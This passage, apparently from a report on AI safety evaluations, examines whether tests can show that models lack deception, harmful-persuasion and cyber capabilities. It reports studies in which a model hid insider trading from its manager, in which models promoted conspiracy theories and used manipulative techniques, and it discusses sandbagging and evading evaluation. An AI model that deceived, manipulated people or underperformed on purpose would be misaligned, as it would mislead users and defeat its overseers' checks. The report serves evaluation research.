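The last mistake affects many of the best-known results. In one experiment that Shkolnikov discusses, GPT-4 played an investment manager under pressure to perform, received an insider tip, traded on it and hid the reason from its manager. The experimenters didn't tell it to lie, but they created the role and the pressure. In another, the deception tasks gave models a goal that they could reach only by deceiving. Newer models did better than older ones at both these tasks and false-belief tasks, which looks like growth in a shared skill. Secret-role games also set goals that require deception. *Four Bridges* (2026), which measures deception in a multi-agent game, acknowledges that its rules make dishonesty a rational strategy and that a model may be less reluctant to deceive someone in a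 game than in real use.

This criticism is a serious problem for the claim that deception arises by itself as intelligence grows, but much less of a problem for findings about ability. An inability argument depends on what a model can do, so it is appropriate for an evaluator to supply the goal. A model that deceives well on request has shown that it has the ability.

The second and third mistakes matter more here because they affect whether a test has measured deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 50 deception benchmarks and finds that all of them test for made-up content, 18% test for leaving things out, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading. Counting false statements mixes lies with errors made from ignorance, and it misses the equivocation that Milkowski's impostors preferred. The count could fall as a model learns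 more facts, even while the model gets better at misleading people.

Shkolnikov's remedy is to compare a falsehood that benefits the model, denying that it traded on the tip, with one that doesn't, confessing to a trade it never made. If the model favours the first much more than the second, the benefit is probably influencing its answer. In experiments with two families of open models, Shkolnikov found some behaviour that only looked deceptive, but also direct evidence that what the listener knew could change a model's preference for misleading them. An evaluator could run the same comparison before and after training a useful skill. If training increased the model's preference for the first falsehood over the second, that would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism than two benchmark scores that rise together.

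## Can harmful persuasion be measured apart from ordinary communication?

Secret-role games reward deception, so they reveal little about how well the same model argues honestly. In a persuasion experiment, a researcher can compare the two by asking one model to convince people of something true and then of something false. If the model does equally well at both, an inability argument cannot rely on it being bad at harmful persuasion.

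Harmful persuasion is hard to isolate because ordinary communication is full of persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on language models, describes influencing other people's beliefs as one of the primary functions of language. Advertisements and good medical advice both do this, so a test that measures only whether a model can change someone's mind will flag every competent assistant.

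### Drawing the line

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation by its method. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons to weigh, whereas manipulation gets around their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this definition, a manipulative message does harm even if it fails to persuade, and people can change their minds without being manipulated. Evaluators therefore have to examine the model's messages as well as their effects.

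Other researchers draw the line at the aim. They pick claims whose truth they can check and use a matched design, in which the model, the task and the audience stay the same and only the aim changes. Suppose that a model told to inform people shifts their beliefs towards the truth by t points on average. When the same model is under orders to mislead, the average shift towards the falsehood is

c × m + (1 − c) × r

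Here c is the share of conversations in which the model tries to mislead, and m is the shift when it does. The shift when it doesn't try is r, which is negative if the model argues for the truth instead. The gap between this total and t can have three causes:

- The model often refuses, so c is low.
- Falsehoods are harder to sell, so m would be low for any persuader.
- This model is bad at misleading people, so m is low for it in particular.

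Refusals can hide a strong ability to mislead. If a model tries to mislead in 20% of conversations (c = 0.2), raising belief in the falsehood by 12 points (m = 12), and refuses in the rest, lowering it by 15 points (r = −15), belief falls by 9.6 points on average. A tester might then conclude that the model cannot mislead anyone. Testers can avoid this error by using a helpful-only model or by counting only the conversations in which the model tried. To tell the other two causes apart, they need a second persuader, such as a person, who faces the same audience.

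### A quiz with paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a comparison with 1,242 people, 888 of whom took a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts. Each question had two possible answers. Some quiz takers worked alone, and the rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer.

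Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. This looks like a huge advantage for the truth, but much of it reflects what people would have answered anyway. Those who worked alone got 70.2% right, and the fairer comparison is with them:

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Change | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer | Change |
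|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | +12.2 | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | +7.8 | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Measured in percentage points, Claude misled people slightly more than it informed them. But it had less room to inform them, since only 29.8% of answers were wrong to begin with. Claude in effect corrected 41% of the wrong answers and made 22% of the right ones wrong, so the rate of correction was almost twice as high. Measured in odds, the two effects were nearly equal. Claude multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.0 when it argued for it, and the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.9. Because the three measures give different results, a developer who wants to use such a test in a safety case should choose the measure before seeing the data.

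Odds are probably the best measure because they account for accuracy having different amounts of room to rise and fall. The human persuaders' figures were about 1.5 and 1.4, so Claude outdid them by a similar margin whether it was informing or misleading, as one would expect if a single skill served both aims. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions was also less symmetrical. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points and lowered it by 17.5, changing the odds of a correct answer by factors of about 1.7 and 2.2.

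Claude lost some of people's trust when it misled them repeatedly. Over the ten-question quiz, compliance with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while compliance with its right answers did not fall significantly. After quiz takers stayed confident of a right answer despite Claude's arguments, their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. In the same situation, compliance with human persuaders barely fell. Keeping someone's trust while misleading them repeatedly may therefore be a harm-specific skill. But the quiz made this unusually hard because Claude had to mislead at random times, whereas a real manipulator would choose when to do it.

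### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories, including faked moon landings and vaccine plots, as Liu and colleagues recount. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) applied the same technique in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model instructed either to promote the theory or to debunk it. They rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

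| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | Conversations in which it tried to promote | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |
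| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |

For GPT-4o, the difference between promoting and debunking was not significant, with or without its safeguards. The safeguards had almost no effect on whether it tried. Of the three newer models in the table, some were more effective at promoting and others at debunking, but on average they raised belief by 20.1 points when promoting and lowered it by 20.3 when debunking. Both figures are well above those for standard GPT-4o. The comparison between generations is loose because each experiment recruited its own participants, but it provides no evidence that models became better at correcting people without also becoming better at misleading them.

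GPT-5.2 looks like an exception because it reduced belief by 14.0 points when told to promote a theory. But it tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against it in 62.5%. A developer could cite this as evidence that the model behaves well, but not that it is unable to persuade.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it much less persuasive, and the formula can split the drop into parts. The model did not promote the theory in 14.8% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those. When it did promote the theory, it must therefore have raised belief by about 7.8 points, compared with roughly 12 for the standard model. Weaker persuasion accounts for about four points of the drop, and not promoting the theory accounts for about three.

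Those 7.8 points came mostly from true statements. The model picked out suggestive facts and left out the context that would have made them harmless, a practice known as paltering. An evaluator who counts false statements would miss this. The most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's promoting conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as its average, so even that model did not depend on obvious lies.

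Debunking did have a larger effect than promotion on some outcomes. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. In the fourth, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the share who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by at most 8.8 points for any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. A developer would therefore find a large gap between harmful and helpful persuasion when measuring what people would share publicly, but no reliable gap when measuring private beliefs.

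The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, from a model with a record of the earlier claims. Few people would get such a correction outside a laboratory. All participants had been undecided, so the results may not apply to firm sceptics or believers.

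### Facts as a means of persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why one skill might serve both aims. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Each model argued for an assigned position using a randomly chosen strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

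The most effective strategy, supplying facts and evidence, shifted opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the prompt only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. Giving the model personal information about the participant, a kind of targeting many people fear, added less than half a point on average. Users want a research assistant to produce relevant facts quickly, so a developer can hardly remove this main source of persuasive power and keep the product useful.

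Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 62% when its prompt asked for facts and 78% when it didn't. Its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower than the August 2024 version's, and it was 3.5 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues would expect a tenfold increase in training compute to add 1.6 points of persuasion, less than the difference between these two versions of the same general-purpose assistant. Outsiders do not know what OpenAI changed in its training. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model of the same size has the same persuasive ability.

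People outside the company can also add the ability. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, draft at least twelve versions of each reply, and trained a second model to predict which one would change a person's mind most. Using the replies it picked raised the shift in people's opinions from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the shift produced by the August 2024 GPT-4o.

It is less clear whether false claims make a model more persuasive or are only a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 made half as many false claims as Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4 but raised belief in conspiracy theories more, which gives the by-product view some further support. However,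 GPT-4o lost much of its persuasive effect when it had to be accurate. The subject probably matters, because political positions usually have plenty of true evidence on both sides, unlike false conspiracy theories.

Most of these political positions are neither true nor false, so the experiments cannot measure harmful persuasion directly, but they can show how large the effects are and how long they last. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. They also doubted that many people would sit through such conversations unpaid.

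### Manipulative techniques on request

Akbulut and colleagues compared different methods of persuasion used for the same aim. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group read cards that favoured one side. A second talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques such as guilt, fear or false urgency. A third talked with the same model, which had the same kind of goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

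In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the prompt asked for them, and 8.8% did when it didn't. The results for participants differed much less. In the table, a figure of 2 means that the odds of the outcome were twice as high as for people who read the cards:

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Told not to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their view of a policy | 2.10 | 1.83 |
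| Reversed their choice of investment | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Reversed their choice of supplement | 1.42 | 0.79 |
| Gave up part of a bonus for a cause | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Invested part of a bonus | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| Gave up part of a bonus for a supplement trial | 1.16 | 1.02 |

The study concludes that how often a model uses manipulative techniques does not consistently predict whether it succeeds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Most of the differences between the two prompts were not statistically significant, but the manipulative prompt had higher odds on eleven of the twelve outcomes and tied on the other. The outcomes share participants and comparison groups, so they are not independent confirmations. Still, the pattern suggests that manipulation slightly increases persuasion, and that the experiments were too small to detect this in individual outcomes.

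Counting manipulative techniques is least reliable where harmful persuasion most resembles ordinary advice. The researchers used a language model to label the techniques, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a harder set with many borderline cases. On a small sample of the harder cases, experts' agreement with the language model was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with laypeople was slightly below zero. Some of the difficulty comes from the definitions. For example, an appeal to fear counts as manipulative if it exaggerates a real danger, so the labeller has to know how great the danger is.

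The outcome figures do not establish harm, because the funds and supplements were fictional and a participant who changed their mind had not necessarily made a worse choice. The figures also depend on the cards, which were unusually persuasive in the health experiments and may have made the model look weak there. Results do not carry over between countries either. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer who tested only British volunteers could not claim that a model was unable to manipulate people in general.

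### How frameworks treat persuasion

Developers and regulators disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. The first version of OpenAI's safety framework tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, but the second, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped it. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, evaluators can measure it, and the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

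OpenAI says it removed persuasion because the category does not meet these criteria and because many of the risks need society-wide solutions. It relies instead on rules against using its products for political campaigning, investigations of influence operations, and support for laws about labelling AI content. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told the magazine that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

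The experiments partly support OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion out. A shift of 10 or 20 points on a rating scale is far less serious than thousands of deaths, and prompt correction reversed the shifts in belief. But the experiments also show that researchers can measure persuasion, so difficulty of measurement is a poor reason to leave it out. OpenAI mainly dropped persuasion of the public. Its list of capabilities for further research still includes social engineering, as part of long autonomous operations, and deception that undermines safeguards.

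By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company's stated concern is large-scale harm. Akbulut and colleagues add that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. Much of the disagreement with OpenAI is therefore about which harms to count, since a chatbot that slightly misleads millions of people might never cause a single event that meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

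The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires providers to always assess harmful manipulation, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and loss of control, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code is voluntary, but a company that follows it must assess manipulation even if its own framework does not track it. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, prohibits subliminal techniques and exploiting vulnerable people only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues consider a definition based only on outcomes too narrow for testing before release, when evaluators can reliably observe the model's behaviour but not its effects on the public.

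Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies directly on inability. It treats the risk from a model that reaches none of the thresholds as acceptable because the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. The matched experiments suggest an easy way to check this for manipulation by measuring how well the model persuades people of the truth. Researchers can include many more participants in such a test because nobody leaves misinformed, and the model has no reason to refuse. If a model can reduce false beliefs by 20 points, its developer should presume that it could instil them about as well, even if it declines when asked. This presumption covers persuasion by argument, but nobody has shown that it extends to bribery or threats, which depend on what the model can offer or withhold.

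## Does a failed test show inability or weak elicitation?

A model that refuses to mislead people will fail a manipulation test however persuasive it is. A model that isn't hiding its ability may also score below it because the tester wrote a poor prompt, left out a tool, allowed only one attempt or stopped the run too early. Goemans and colleagues call such failures "prosaic underelicitation" to distinguish them from sandbagging, in which the model underperforms on purpose.

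Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the part of that performance that testers have missed:

elicitation gap = attainable performance − measured performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the standard for elicitation at what a motivated bad actor could achieve through fine-tuning, better prompts or more computation. Because some further improvement is always possible, the paper treats the right amount of effort as an open question. Goemans and colleagues would match the effort to the attacker. Modest elicitation may be enough when the risk model concerns unsophisticated attackers, but a risk model with skilled attackers requires the best techniques available.

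### Refusals

*SafeArena* (2025) tests web-browsing AI agents on both safe and harmful tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed fewer of the harmful tasks than other models, partly because it refused 57.6% of direct requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compares models' scores on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge with how often they answer dangerous chemistry questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the knowledge test, but o1 answered only 10–15% of the dangerous questions, while GPT-4o answered 50%. A tester who counted only dangerous answers would have thought GPT-4o several times more capable than o1.

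The refusal rate also depends on the software around the model. In *BountyBench* (2025), a cybersecurity test, o3 refused 14.1% of the time inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and 0.37% of the time inside another agent. Codex's prompt included an instruction to be safe, while the other agent's prompt described the model as a security expert looking for bugs to report.

METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) call a failure "spurious" if a little training or a bug fix would remove it on almost any task. Spurious failures include refusing, giving up early, formatting an answer wrongly and waiting for a human who isn't there. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix for one task may cause trouble on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of time, but one that checks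 less will make more mistakes on other tasks. Only real failures are good evidence of inability, but METR called its classification an informed guess that it had not tested experimentally.

### Prompts, scaffolding and tools

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare the sizes of these effects. It measures a technique by how much more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without it. If a model trained with compute C does as well with a new tool as an unaided model trained with C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain was therefore more than 20, and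 the extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are rough because they come from other people's papers and often apply to one kind of task. Researchers are also more likely to publish a technique that worked.

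The first competent round of elicitation seems to matter most. METR (2024) tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks for AI agents. The raw model succeeded at 5%, and OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30%. METR then added better prompts and tools, and a second model to choose among possible actions. This raised the rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Reasoning models, which appeared later that year, gained much more from further post-training, so the eight-point gain was not an upper limit.

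METR (2026) compared its standard scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. Neither did significantly better than METR's scaffolds on its time-horizon tasks. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of random redraws of the data, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) barely changed its result.

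Other tests show larger effects. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

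The 28-point difference excludes runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points, so a bug alone could have hidden much of what the model could do. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. The two results are compatible because METR started from scaffolds it had developed over years, while Starace started from a standard default. A developer can't assume that its own first setup is as good as METR's.

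METR suggested in 2024 that dangerous skills may have more room for easy improvement, because developers have already optimised their models for ordinary tasks. That would weaken an inability argument. Customer demand helps to draw out the shared skills, but developers have less commercial reason to draw out harm-specific ones.

### Attempts and computation

A model also needs enough attempts and enough computation at run time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured both effects in six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They raised the token limits above those that published evaluations typically use and, separately, compared each model's first answer with the best it reached when it could keep submitting. The gains are in percentage points:

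| Test | Token limit raised from | To | Gain from higher limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |

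The two gains overlap, since repeated answers also use tokens. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. Higher limits produced only small gains on the software tests, partly because the starting points were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%.

Repeated attempts help an attacker more when someone can recognise the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it wasn't. An attacker often gets this feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or fails. A tester who allows only one attempt at such a task is therefore setting a much harder task than the attacker faces.

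Limits on computation matter especially in cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks became solvable only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI also found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' 80% time horizon (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) from about 2 hours to 14.

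A fixed token limit mostly hides the ability to do long tasks. In AISI's data, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person an hour needs millions of tokens, and one that takes a week needs billions. AISI's simulated corporate network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

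A score that is still rising when the tokens run out is only a lower bound on capability, so testers should plot performance against the token limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found that none levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 100 million tokens on one such attack, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at what looked like a floor in its capability. A flat curve is much better evidence of inability than a single low score, although a better scaffold might still raise the plateau.

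At AISI's 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average. Ruling out a 0.1% success rate with 99% confidence takes 4,603 failed runs, which would cost about $46,000 for one task, or $3.3 million for the 71 tasks in AISI's suite. The real cost would probably be higher, because failed runs tend to use the whole budget. A developer with less to spend has to choose between many short runs, which may all fail for lack of tokens, and a few long ones, which are more likely to miss a rare success by chance.

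### What helpful-only models and fine-tuning can establish

The most direct way to deal with refusals is to test a helpful-only model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls these "low-refusal models" and recommends them because motivated attackers can often get past a model's refusals with jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning. If the helpful-only version succeeds, the developer has to argue that the released model's refusals will hold as a safeguard, rather than that the model lacks the ability.

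If the helpful-only version of a model fails a test, refusal is unlikely to be the reason, but the model may still have had a bad prompt, too few tokens or no suitable tools. It must also be similar enough to the released model for the result to apply to both. Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because companies usually keep helpful-only versions private. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions harmless enough that models would answer them. This worked for testing knowledge but would not work for testing whether a model can carry out a long attack.

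Fine-tuning on good demonstrations deals with more of the causes, because it can teach a model to use its tools properly, keep going after a mistake and present its answer in the right form. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) examines when fine-tuning draws out an ability that prompting does not. Failure after such training is therefore stronger evidence of inability, although Goemans and colleagues warn that a state's hackers may have better training data, such as a private database of vulnerabilities.

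A higher score after fine-tuning on demonstrations is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. The difference hardly matters if attackers can train the model in the same way. If they can only send it messages, the fine-tuned score may overstate the danger, though that is safer than understating it.

### An advantage over later users

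If evaluators and users work under the same conditions, the many users of a public model will probably find something that a few evaluators missed. Evaluators therefore need advantages that users lack, such as a helpful-only model, the ability to fine-tune, larger budgets and more generous scoring. METR's guidelines allow a tester to repair a spurious failure and continue the run, or to count the run as a success.

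Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* uses the term "bounding adversaries" for people who stand in for the real attackers and should be at least as dangerous. Meeting that standard becomes difficult when the attackers' methods keep improving, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer could match the whole machine-learning research community. Like Clymer and colleagues, it suggests forecasting improvements and repeating the tests. If anyone can download the weights, evaluators lose most of their advantage, since users can remove the refusals and fine-tune the model themselves.

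An inability argument accounts for later improvements in elicitation with a safety margin. The measured score must stay below the developer's limit even after adding allowances for the remaining elicitation gap and for techniques that people will invent while the model is in use. Suppose the limit is a 40-hour cyber task and the model has an 80% time horizon of 2 hours when tested with 2.5 million tokens, so the margin appears to be twentyfold. If a budget of 50 million tokens raises the horizon to 14 hours, as AISI found for the leading models, less than a threefold margin remains for everything that users may discover later.

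Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start before a model reaches the dangerous level. They expected that many people could develop improvements because most are cheap. The Frontier Model Forum suggests either leaving room for better techniques or giving test results an expiry date.

### Harmless tasks as a check

Overlap between helpful and harmful skills weakens indirect inability arguments, but it can help testers detect poor elicitation. Suppose a harmful task and a harmless one need the same skills at the same level. A model that does well at the harmless task has those skills, so if it fails the harmful one, testers should suspect a refusal or weak elicitation before concluding that the model is incapable.

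The refusal rate helps distinguish inability from weak elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of the harmless tasks and 10% of the harmful ones, but refused 80% of the harmful ones. It then succeeded at half of the harmful tasks it tried (0.10 ÷ 0.20), which is close to its harmless score and doesn't support an inability claim. If it never refused, refusals can't explain the 50-point difference. The tester should then read the transcripts to rule out spurious failures before concluding that the model lacks a harm-specific skill.

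The inference holds only if the hardest step is the same in both tasks. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) discusses a test in which AI agents find, repair and exploit faults in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the faults when the testers told it which mechanism was broken, so most of the difficulty lay in finding them. A high repair score with such hints shows very little about whether the model could find a fault to attack.

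The harmless score also has to reflect real skill. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, passed 97.3% of 300 repair tasks on an earlier benchmark. The faults were public, so the model may have remembered the developers' fixes. Each task also tested the repair against only one example attack, so a repair could pass by preventing that crash without removing the fault. A tester who trusted the 97.3% might blame weak elicitation when the model failed a harmful task it could not do. This mistake creates extra work for the developer but does not make an unsafe model look safe.

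Finally, the model needs the same tools, tokens and number of attempts on both tasks, and the harmful task must not require much additional skill. For example, Cicero's success at planning would not have meant that testers had underestimated its ability to persuade.

Failure on the harmless task does not confirm inability either, because the whole setup may be faulty. METR treats a low success rate on easy tasks as a warning sign of weak elicitation. Testers should therefore include some harmless tasks that the model should be able to do easily.

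### A cybersecurity example

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) comes close to an ideal match. Agents face 20 challenges on a dummy server. In one version, the server appears to be on the tester's own machine, where attacking it is plainly harmless, and a judge records the share of challenges in which the agent succeeds, P. In the other, a dummy server appears at the address of a live service, and a judge records the share that the agent refuses, R. The two results give a combined score:

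U = P × (1 − R)

Suppose an agent succeeds at 18 of 20 challenges on the local server and refuses 16 at the live address. P is then 0.9, R is 0.8 and U is 0.18. The agent can do 90% of the work and scores low only because it refuses, but someone who saw only U might think it weak. U equals the agent's actual success rate at the live address only if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty. If it refuses the challenges it would have failed anyway, U is too low.

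*BountyBench* compares two less closely matched skills, repairing faults and exploiting them. Claude Code repaired 87.5% of the faults and exploited 57.5%, with no recorded refusals. Codex with o3 repaired 90% and exploited 47.5%, but it refused some tasks. If those refusals were spread evenly across the tasks, it succeeded at about 55% of the exploits it attempted, still far below its repair score. Refusal therefore explains none of the difference for Claude Code and probably little of it for Codex. Repairs may be easier, or the models may need better elicitation for attacks. The two scores can't distinguish these explanations, but exploit rates this high would defeat an inability argument in either case.

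### Do companies' reports support their claims?

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of publishing test results without explaining why those results indicate safety. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why it thought the models could not yet do so. Google DeepMind published scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human performance.

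Stein-Perlman also argues that companies elicit their models poorly, and says the examples are cherry-picked because the public information does not allow a systematic analysis:

- Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6.
- Google DeepMind raised its score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts.
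- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

In the first example, elicitation made ten times as much difference as a new version of the model. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman wanted the company to explain why. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber skills, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests did not establish it.

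Readers on the forum where the criticism appeared disagreed about its importance. One defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continued learning, so good scores on them are weak evidence of real-world usefulness. On that view, weak elicitation matters less. Another reader asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. A third said that Claude Sonnet 4 could already find previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that anyone who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill. Stein-Perlman conceded that the tests might not matter much, because companies seemed unlikely to change their decisions in response to them.

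The defence of high thresholds would be stronger if companies made it themselves and showed which real tasks their models still fail. The complaint about missing explanations also still stands, because readers can't judge whether a threshold is reasonable without knowing what it represents.

Other work supports the complaint about transparency. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out important context, including how much access the evaluators had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends more openness about chemical and biological tests. AISI wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, time and spending, so that readers can tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the test was too restricted.

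In its account of industry practice, the Frontier Model Forum accepts much of this in principle. It advises developers to check whether low scores reflect refusals, to separate easily fixed problems from fundamental limits, and to consider whether weak elicitation affected the result. It also says reports may explain how developers chose their thresholds. But the account describes the industry as a whole, so it can't show that a particular report followed this advice.

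## What if the skill under test is also needed to fake the result?

Better prompts, more tokens or further training can correct weak elicitation, because nothing is working against the correction. Sandbagging is harder to correct because the model underperforms on purpose. It has to recognise the test, see a reason to do badly, and fail in a believable way. This deception uses situational awareness and planning, and evaluators test these same skills to show that a model cannot scheme. Anthropic calls a model's ability to undermine its own evaluation and oversight "covert capabilities".

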